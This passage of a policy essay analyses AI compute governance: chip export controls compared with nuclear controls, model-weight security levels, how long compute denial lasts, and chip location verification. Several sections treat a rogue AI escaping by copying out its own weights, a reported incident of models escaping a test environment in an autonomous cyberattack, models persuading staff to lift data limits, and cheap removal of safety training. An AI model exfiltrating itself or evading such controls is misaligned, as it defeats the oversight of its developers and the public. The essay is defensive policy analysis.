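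Huang's claim that China can make the chips itself is weaker. By the estimate cited earlier, Huawei's 2026 output will equal 1–2% of what American companies make. Iran can enrich its own uranium, but that is not a reason to sell it centrifuges. Patel asked why Chinese companies would want Nvidia's better chips if they could do equally well without them. Huang replied that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That is true, but it implies that Nvidia's chips would leave them better off. Zvi holds Nvidia shares, but in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* he calls the claim that China already has all the chips it needs flatly false.

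Huang makes a better point about thresholds when he says China already has more than enough compute to train a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which can find serious security flaws in widely used software. The estimates in the previous section support him, since even strict controls would leave Chinese companies enough chips for dozens of large training runs. Patel answers that he isn't relying on a threshold, because more compute lets a country train such a model sooner and run more copies of it, and a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. AI's value grows gradually with compute, which here favors controls, because every chip withheld slightly reduces the number of copies. The same reasoning applies to a rogue system. Chip controls probably couldn't stop it from running, but they might limit how many copies it could run.

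The remark about a billion users would be a strong argument against setting the line low enough to deny a rogue system every machine it could run on. It doesn't count against the controls Amodei wants, which cover data center chips but not family computers.

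## Keep model weights from being copied

Anyone who copies a finished model's weights can skip training, the stage where chip controls work best. Sastry and colleagues consider this a significant limitation of the comparison with uranium.

If thieves steal a kilogram of uranium, the owner's stock shrinks by a kilogram, and if police recover it, the thieves no longer have it. But an intruder can copy model weights without altering the original file, as SecurityWeek notes, so the owner may never learn of the theft, and recovering one copy doesn't rule out others.

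### Why bomb designs were not enough

Design is a small part of the work of building a nuclear bomb. In the 1960s, three young physicists designed one from open literature in about three person-years, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2025). The project's planners estimated that producing 50 kg of plutonium would take a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, with a staff of several hundred.

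Libya went beyond a paper exercise but still failed to build a bomb. The Khan network sold it centrifuge parts and drawings of a working bomb. When Libya gave up the program in 2003, it told inspectors that it had produced no enriched uranium (IAEA, 2008). By then, the program had been failing for three decades, according to Braut-Hegghammer (2016).

Sastry and colleagues cite two works from 2014 to show that design information is often not enough for proliferation, but both works complicate the point. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any state could now build basic 1960s-style centrifuges without foreign help. Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programs and told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research program is still hard, and Libya and possibly Iraq failed at it. Most capable countries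 have chosen not to build a bomb. If Kemp is right, export controls explain less of the nuclear regime's success than advocates of chip controls tend to assume. Advanced chips are harder to make than basic centrifuges, though, so controls on them may work better for now.

The other work, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons*, is mostly about biological weapons. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary, it argues that analysts wrongly apply a nuclear framework to these weapons, treating scarce material as the main obstacle when the main obstacle is knowledge. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about six years and $10 million trying to make biological weapons and failed at every stage.

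Stolen knowledge did have some value in the nuclear case, but a country that had it would still have needed years to build a plant. In 1964 the contractor Union Carbide estimated that the most industrialized countries would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant, or five if they had some technical knowledge of American work, according to the National Security Archive.

Stolen model weights save a thief far more work than stolen instructions do, because the weights contain the skill itself. It takes a trained microbiologist to use a stolen protocol for growing anthrax, whereas a stolen model can already do whatever its developer trained it to do. Whoever holds the model needs only enough machine learning expertise to run it, and a model that had escaped by copying itself might supply that expertise too.

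### What a copy saves, and what it still needs

RAND (2024), an American research organization, lists only two things a thief needs to use stolen weights: compute for inference and the model's architecture (the layout of its network), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, shows how much computing a group can avoid by copying a model instead of training one. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the weights, and its developer published unusually full figures. Training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, the version of the H100 made for China. A group with a single server of eight H800s would have needed about 40 years to do the same work. But the same server can hold a copy of the model, whose 671 billion weights take up about 340 gigabytes at half a byte each, and start running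 it the day the download finishes. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, training cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments, and the server costs $16 an hour.

Improving a copied model also takes much less compute than training one. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a model much better at mathematics and programming, mainly through reinforcement learning. This took about 147,000 chip-hours, 5% of the amount used to train V3. The same work would take two years on one server or 12 days on 512 chips. Removing a model's safeguards takes even less. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight model from Meta with one graphics processor and less than $200.

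Once a model's weights have been stolen, published by the developer or copied out by the model itself, rules about large training runs constrain the holder only if they want to build a successor from scratch. Chip controls can do little to stop the holder from running a copy, but denying them a few hundred chips can still slow improvements like the one from DeepSeek's V3 to R1.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. American developers have warned the authorities about foreign competitors doing this. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that developers may be able to stop direct attempts fairly easily, but that competitors can also buy records of other customers' conversations. Chip controls have more effect on distillation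 than on the theft of weights, because the copier still has to train a model.

### How well developers guard their weights

By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time have leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online. In 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Both leaks came from people who had received the weights legitimately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because copying weights leaves the originals in place and a competent thief could go undetected.

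RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, which developers and governments now use as a common scale:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, copies tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
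| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, except in production use |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for reaching SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

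The large size of the weights file helps the defender. The ten-trillion-weight model from earlier sections takes up 5 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send out in just over an hour. If hardware limited outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second, the same theft would take 58 days. Text takes up so little space that this limit would still allow about 4,000 simultaneous conversations. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it had begun to restrict outgoing data for this reason. A limit on network traffic would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, so the building needs guarding as well.

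Weights are also easier to protect than the methods used to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that weights are a single digital object, while methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation can reveal one. In this respect weights are more like uranium than a bomb design, because the owner knows what needs to be secured.

It is hard to tell from public statements how well any particular company protects its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says some developers commit to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, roughly SL3, while others have made no public commitment. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend protection for particular dangerous capabilities, but these recommendations don't show which protections are in place.

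Anthropic's commitments have become more conditional. Its earlier policy promised to pause development if the company couldn't put the required protections in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research center GovAI, reports that the 2026 version treats some protections, including one of RAND's levels, as worthwhile only if other companies match them. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the policy requires protection against insiders and advises the whole industry to extend this to everyone up to the chief executive, naming SL4. Anthropic's argument about competitors has some force, since a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. But a plan to deny compute to a rogue system depends on the security of the least secure developer with a dangerous model, and waiting for other companies to act doesn't improve that developer's security.

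RAND's levels rank human attackers, but a model, unlike uranium, might itself try to escape. A model that writes code for its developer already has some of an insider's access. In July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Escaping a test environment is less serious than escaping with the weights, because a developer can still switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but the two require overlapping skills. A security blogger who read *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that offensive cyber capability had driven more of the report's changes than anything else, including changes to its appendix on weight security.

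Some defenses work against both a spy stealing the weights and a model trying to copy out its own. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows both equally, provided the model can't persuade an employee to lift the limit.

### The export control of 2025

In January 2025 the Biden administration put model weights under export control for the first time. Companies would have needed a license to export the weights of an unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and close allies. The control also exempted unpublished models less powerful than the best published one. The Trump administration declined to enforce it in May 2025 and repealed it in November 2026.

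The control would probably have covered less than its drafters expected. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its frontier models are at or below the threshold, which better methods had made obsolete in under two years. A license requirement also applies only to lawful transfers, so it wouldn't have stopped a thief or an escaping model.

American law protects bomb designs much more strictly than model weights. The physicists' design from the 1960s was secret from the moment they wrote it, although they had used only public sources, because the law treats such information as "born classified". The National Security Archive finds it hard to fault that protection, even though fissile material remains the main barrier to building a bomb. Oddly, the government automatically classifies a design that is useless without a reactor or an enrichment plant, but has no comparable rule for weights, which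 need only a rack of chips to run. The obvious explanation is that weights are commercial products, and classifying them would stop most companies from selling access to their models.

### How far published models trail the frontier

Protecting the weights of a leading model matters less once an open-weight model can do the same things. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Its 2024 estimate, which used different methods, was about a year. The best open-weight models now come from China. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that researchers thought China's embrace of open weights was closing its capability gap with the United States.

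The three-month lag is an average across standard tests, and open-weight models may lag further behind on long or unusual tasks. But even a one-year lag would limit what guarding weights can achieve. Under the exemption in the 2025 rule, a model with unpublished weights would no longer have been controlled once an open-weight model overtook it, perhaps within months of its release.

A stolen model can still be more dangerous than an equally capable published one. A developer that plans to publish can test the model first and leave dangerous material out of its training data. A thief gets whatever the company kept for its own use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip out the model's safeguards and redistribute it widely.

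Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 for putting controls in place before capable weights became widely available. It is already too late to do this for models as capable as those of 2024, because the public can download better ones and nobody can recall them. Good security can still prevent the weights of the strongest late-2026 models from being copied, but it restricts access to that level of capability only until someone releases the weights of an equally capable model.

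## Work out how long denial lasts

If nobody leaks, steals or publishes the weights of a dangerous model, anyone else who wants an equally capable one must train it, and chip controls can keep the necessary compute out of reach for a time. Denial lasts until an actor who was denied that compute can reach the capability anyway. How long that takes depends on how quickly compute gets cheaper and how quickly better methods reduce the amount needed.

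### How enrichment became cheaper

Physics sets a minimum on the amount of fissile material in a bomb. A bare sphere of weapon-grade uranium must weigh about 50 kg to sustain a chain reaction. Designers can use less uranium if they surround it with material that reflects neutrons back or compress it with explosives. But they had worked out both methods by 1945, and later reductions have been modest.

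Enriching uranium for bombs has become much cheaper. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb went through calutrons, which used magnets to separate the isotopes in a beam of uranium ions. The plant at Oak Ridge had more than 1,100 calutrons and over 20,000 workers. After the war, gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, replaced calutrons, and centrifuges later replaced diffusion. Diffusion takes about 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit, while modern centrifuges take about 50. A bomb requires 5,000 units, so the centrifuges for one bomb a year draw only about 30 kilowatts, the same as 24 H100s.

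Centrifuges made nonproliferation harder because they were easier to hide than diffusion plants, which were enormous and could use as much power as a city. Iran started building a centrifuge plant inside a mountain near Qom, and Western leaders exposed it in 2009. Older methods also remained available. Iraq built calutrons in the 1980s, partly from published American documents, and inspectors learned of them only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded by controlling centrifuge parts and widening inspection powers.

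The people enforcing nuclear controls had decades to adapt. The electricity needed for a given amount of uranium enrichment fell fifty-fold over about thirty years, an efficiency gain of roughly 14% a year, while the number of separative work units needed for a bomb stayed the same. In AI, compute is getting cheaper, and the amount needed for a given capability is falling much faster than the price.

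### The two rates of progress

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI estimated in 2024, from its database of AI chips, that price-performance grows about 1.3-fold a year for training hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses this estimate. It is rough, partly because large customers negotiate their prices and smugglers charge a premium.

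Hardware seems to be improving faster for running models than for arithmetic alone. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. So each unit of arithmetic capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, probably because newer chips have more and faster memory. A plan against a rogue system that would only run copies of itself should therefore assume faster hardware progress than 1.3-fold.

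Algorithmic progress is the fall in compute needed for a given AI capability as methods improve. The usual estimate is a threefold fall each year. Barnett takes this figure from an Epoch AI study that fitted a statistical model to results from more than 200 language models released between 2012 and 2023. In that study, the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That range corresponds to a yearly fall of anywhere from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Epoch AI was still using the threefold figure when it reviewed its work from 2025, and attributed the gains to new training techniques and better data.

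Patel and Han (2026) measured progress more directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on different combinations of the best-known public training recipes and datasets from various years between 2019 and 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these make a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

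This estimate is probably too low for the largest models. Patel and Han's runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the compute used to train a strong 2026 model, and they point out that much research on model design served to make very large runs possible at all. They also left out reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the recent gains. But they think data quality may matter less for large models, so part of the gain they found might not carry over.

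Prices suggest a faster rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given test score falls each year by closer to tenfold than the thousandfold suggested by some earlier work. It counts the price of the whole answer instead of the price per token, because reasoning models write many tokens. The tenfold figure includes cheaper hardware, and sellers may also have cut their profits, so algorithmic progress alone must be slower. The figure is still useful for judging the risk from rented compute, because a rogue system that can pay for one copy this year could pay for about ten equally capable ones next year.

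### Followers reach old capabilities while leaders reach new ones

Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic and hardware progress among the things that could make compute governance less effective. They cite *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which separates two effects of that progress. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model of a given capability. The performance effect is that every actor can train a better model with the same budget.

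Suppose a leading company can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP and a small group can afford one of 10^23. If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year and methods improve threefold, the same money buys 3.9 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) as it did the year before. The small group can then match the company's current model in about five years. The company improves at the same rate, so it will still have a thousand times as much effective compute as the group, or more if it has increased its spending.

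Denying compute can therefore preserve a lead for much longer than it can keep a particular capability from spreading. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, so governments should use the time before others catch up to prepare defenses. For example, a company whose model finds security flaws in common software can get them fixed before smaller groups have a similar model.

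The interval helps less against a rogue system, because the leaders' own models are the most likely to become dangerous first, and such a model has the new capability from the start. Denial can still delay a second group trying to train an equally dangerous model, or the rogue system trying to train its own successor.

### A formula for the shelf life

Let C be the compute needed today to train a model with the dangerous capability. The denied actor can afford only C/R, where R is its shortfall. Hardware progress multiplies what its budget buys by h each year, and algorithmic progress divides the requirement by a. After T years, the actor catches up when

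(C/R) × h^T = C / a^T

The C cancels, leaving R = (h × a)^T. Taking logarithms gives

T = ln R / (ln h + ln a)

With R = 1,000, h = 1.35 and a = 3, denial lasts 4.9 years. It would last 23 years if only hardware improved, and 2.7 years if methods improved tenfold a year. Using Epoch's figure of 1.3 for h raises the 4.9 years to 5.1. In the nuclear case, a was close to 1 and the fall in electricity use suggests an h of about 1.14, so a thousandfold shortfall would have lasted about 53 years.

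An actor who can't buy new chips gets nothing from hardware progress. Then h equals 1, so its logarithm is zero and the formula becomes T = ln R / ln a. The table gives both versions for a thousandfold shortfall. The last two rows cover an acceleration that is possible given the evidence from 2026.

| Yearly algorithmic progress (a) | Basis | Can buy new chips (h = 1.3) | Stuck with old chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
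| 1 | No progress | 26 years | Forever |
| 1.9 | Patel and Han, small models | 7.6 years | 10.8 years |
| 3 | Epoch AI's usual figure | 5.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 9 | Twice the usual pace | 2.8 years | 3.1 years |
| 27 | Three times the usual pace | 1.9 years | 2.1 years |

In the middle row, cutting an actor off from new chips adds only 1.2 years, because most of the actor's gains come from algorithmic progress. The actor's old chips also fail, and if they last six years on average, denial lasts 7.4 years instead of 6.3.

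Tightening the controls brings diminishing returns, because T depends on the logarithm of R. On the usual figures, making the shortfall ten times larger adds 1.7 years of delay, and doubling the price of smuggled chips adds about six months. An actor that doubles its budget every year would overcome the thousandfold shortfall in 3.4 years instead of 5.1, which is one way a fast-growing world supply of chips could undermine a plan.

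The formula also shows that small stocks of chips matter more than their number suggests, because their owner can wait for training methods to improve. The 63 H100s that can hold a ten-trillion-weight model would need 127 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, about 500 times as long as the three months that 32,000 H100s would need. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, the owner could wait 5.7 years and then train an equally capable model on the same 63 chips in three months. A legal threshold in FLOP would likewise have to fall threefold a year to keep covering the same capability.

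All these figures assume that the actor has to train its own model. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by three months to a year, which is shorter than every entry in the table. While developers keep publishing such strong models, the public will usually be able to download a capability years before a group with a thousandfold compute shortfall could have trained it.

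Even five years of denial would be too short for some of the proposed controls to become widespread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chips with built-in limits on their use would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. If chipmakers started today, the period in which the capabilities of 2026 models can be denied would probably end before most chips had these limits. The limits could still help deny the capabilities of later models.

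### Whether progress sped up in 2026

The formula assumes constant rates, but several sets of figures published in late 2026 cast doubt on that. The most discussed are in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), where OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He wanted developers to use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety standards.

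*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss on a test text. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

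In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two connected straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend.

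The 7.1 figure should not be used as a in the formula, because a counts only better methods, and the loss also falls when a company trains on more compute. Raschka wished that OpenAI had plotted the same results against training FLOP, which would have helped to separate the two. Loss also doesn't convert simply to compute, since each further reduction of the same size usually takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

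The flat years before 2026 may explain much of the jump. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then within months fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research and used more compute. If so, methods were improving steadily and the results arrived late. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that pretraining had hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He adds that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, but he doubts that the acceleration is just an artifact.

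Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this curve also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. Two indexes that combine many tests of what models can do, one from METR and one from Epoch AI, show no matching break in trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for putting models on a single scale even if they haven't taken the same tests.

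Part of the mismatch comes from reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't capture. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when working on an answer. Those tokens take inference compute, so an actor with few chips can copy the training method and still lack the compute for the long chains of reasoning that make it effective.

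### The evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR unusual access to study whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the main estimate, from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the gain but could cite no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says at the start that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check METR's reasoning.

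Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if the pace of overall progress doubled without compute growing faster, methods must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Their pace must have more than doubled because capability also depends on training compute, which did not speed up. The usual threefold yearly gain from methods would then become a gain of between 9 and 27 times (3² to 3³), the values of *a* in the last two rows of the table.

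The speed-up may come from training models to reason, a less alarming explanation than AI-run research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, nostalgebraist responded to the METR assessment by comparing companies. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If Anthropic simply began large-scale reasoning training later, AI-run research need not have caused its speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and credited reasoning models.

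The cause matters because it affects how long the fast rate will last. A thousandfold shortfall lasts 4.3 years if methods improve ninefold for one year and threefold a year after that, but 2.8 years if the ninefold rate continues. The public evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. A cautious planner would use *a* = 3 as the central estimate, check that the plan still works with *a* = 9, and revise both values at least once a year.

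### Whether compute caps would slow the research

Governments could try to make denial last longer by slowing algorithmic progress. Researchers need compute for their experiments, so limiting compute might also limit how many new methods they find. Barnett tested this idea on 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated how many operations the original paper's experiments took and how fast the hardware was. He then calculated how many of the papers would have fit under various compute caps.

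About half of the innovations would have fit under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The experiments for the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine. One H100 could repeat them all in little more than a day. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no total compute, but some of these needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading the memory needed in training across many processors, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

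Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His method probably exaggerates the effect of a cap in one way, because researchers with less hardware could have run their experiments for longer or designed smaller ones. But it also misses failed experiments, the earlier work that each paper built on, and later tests of whether an idea still helped at large scale. A cap may hurt those tests most, and his data doesn't include the closed companies that run the biggest ones.

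These experiments also need more compute each year. Their total operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware they used grew about 2.1-fold, both faster than price-performance. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might have a noticeable effect.

If a worldwide cap did halve the pace, so that methods improved 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, a thousandfold shortfall would last 8.5 years instead of 5.1. That would add more time than making the shortfall ten times larger, but every major developer would have to obey the cap. Capping only the denied actor changes little, since it can read what everyone else publishes.

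### If the denied party does its own research

An actor that invents its own methods doesn't have to wait for others to publish theirs. Denying compute probably does little to stop a state the size of China from inventing its own. Even strict export controls would leave Chinese firms with millions of H100-equivalents, and Barnett thinks rival states already have enough hardware for current algorithmic research. Of the 17 innovations he listed for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five itself, although he cautions that companies tend to cite their own work.

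A rogue system with a few dozen chips is in a much weaker position. Cotra uses a simple model in which research speed depends equally on labor and experiment compute:

research speed ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

Suppose the system had ten times the research labor of a leading company but a thousandth of its experiment compute. Its research would progress at a tenth of the company's speed. If the company's research improves methods threefold a year, the system's would improve them by about 12% a year. If it relied only on its own research, it would need almost 19 years to overcome a thousandfold shortfall, even if it could buy new chips. If it also used everyone else's methods, it would need 4.7 years, about five months less than if it did no research of its own.

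Ten times a company's labor is a generous assumption, because AI researchers also need chips to run, which leaves fewer for experiments. METR (2026) adds that agents might be able to solve textbook problems in AI training but not improve the highly optimized methods used at the frontier.

But the square-root estimate may underestimate how much progress is possible with very little compute. Half of the innovations Barnett examined needed no more than eight H100s. According to 4o4-ai, a public contest to train a small language model quickly on eight H100s produced 77 successive records between May 2024 and March 2026. If small experiments are enough, abundant AI labor could make up for much of the missing compute.

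An escaped model might also take its developer's training methods with it, particularly if it had helped write the training code. If those methods were two years ahead of anything published, and methods become three times as efficient each year, the system's compute shortfall would be nine times smaller from the start. A thousandfold shortfall would then last 3.5 years instead of 5.1. Keeping training methods secret would therefore do nearly as much for denial as making the chip shortage ten times worse, though methods are harder to guard than a file of weights.

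## Restore control over chips already sold

The calculations so far assume that a chip works for whoever holds it until it breaks. Nobody can switch off uranium remotely, but chipmakers can add the location reporting and shutdown features mentioned earlier. Writers on AI policy call such features hardware-enabled mechanisms, whether they are in the chip, its firmware or the server around it.

The closest nuclear equivalent is the coded lock on a warhead. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American warheads in Europe, some of which were on allied bases with only a few American guards. The first locks were little more than combination locks, while later versions sit deep inside the weapon and disable it after too many wrong codes. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 of its strategic warheads were in Ukraine, but Moscow still controlled the launch codes. Many analysts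 thought Ukrainian engineers could have bypassed the controls with enough time. Ukraine had sent all the warheads to Russia by 1996.

A lock on a nuclear warhead delays a thief, but one with enough time and skill could take out the plutonium and put it in a new bomb. Nobody can build a working AI chip from the transistors of a locked one, so a good lock on a chip would deny a thief nearly everything of value.

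Locks also depend on the people who use them. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, said the launch codes for Minuteman missiles were all zeros for years, so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force denies this. Data center operators lose money whenever their chips stop, so they too would be tempted to get around a lock.

### Timing a signal to locate a chip

The most developed mechanism checks roughly where a chip is. GPS is no use for this, because the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Instead, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, times a message to the chip and back:

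1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number was random, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

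Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours, and routing and signing add delay. A cheat can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't remove delay to make it look nearer.

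A cautious regulator would allow for a faster route, such as a radio link. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on LessWrong, describes a proposal from the think tank CNAS that uses the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, a signal can travel at most 1,500 km and back in 10 milliseconds. The nearest part of China likely to hold a data center, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. So a chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or anywhere on the mainland.

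The same reasoning shows where landmarks have to go. If forbidden territory begins D kilometers from the landmark, a chip must reply within 2D/300 milliseconds to prove it is outside that territory. Signals travel through fiber at only two-thirds the speed of light, so a chip in a permitted location must be less than two-thirds of D from the landmark to pass, and closer still on real networks. This is easy to arrange in Malaysia but much harder in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A chip there would have about a millisecond to receive the message, sign it and reply.

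The equipment is cheap. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total. The larger sum would buy only about 400 H100s at the price C4ADS found. Existing chips would need a firmware update, which might cost less than a million dollars. James Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that he doesn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia.

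Researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s, using rented Google Cloud servers as landmarks. At least one company, GeoComply, sells checks of this kind, which it advertises in *Location verification for export controls*.

### CSET's assessment

In September 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The paper compares ways to check where exported chips are, judging each on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It concludes that timed signals, or pings, and physical inspections are the most feasible. It considers pings more robust than inventory software, inspections by mail or video, and other forms of geolocation.

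Pings are also more cost-effective than inspections, according to a companion analysis from CSET, and the advantage grows as companies deploy more chips. CSET therefore proposes pinging chips routinely and sending a small number of inspectors to follow up suspicious results. It calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial", which sounds like more than the price of a few hundred servers. The system also needs staff to keep records and investigate leads.

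CSET makes three recommendations about who should do this. Companies should start with whatever method they prefer, so that the government can compare results before it requires one. A single body should be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. And a certified third party should run the landmarks, because a chipmaker has a conflict of interest when it checks its own customers. According to McGuire, Huang told the Senate in December that he couldn't be held accountable for which companies his customers sold Nvidia's chips to, which supports the second recommendation.

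CSET expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. One is their imprecision. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, and even that requires timing a signal's round trip to within a third of a millisecond. At that accuracy, a regulator couldn't distinguish two neighboring data centers, or even tell whether a chip was in Singapore or across the strait in Malaysia.

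A more serious problem is that a chip that doesn't reply may be in China, but may also be in a repair shop or behind a badly configured firewall. If there were 5 million tracked chips abroad and 1% were offline on a typical day, 50,000 wouldn't reply, as many as Megaspeed's missing chips. Investigators would have to look for chips that didn't reply for weeks, especially large groups that stopped replying at the same time. If a smuggler kept chips off the internet, investigators could learn that they were missing but not where they were.

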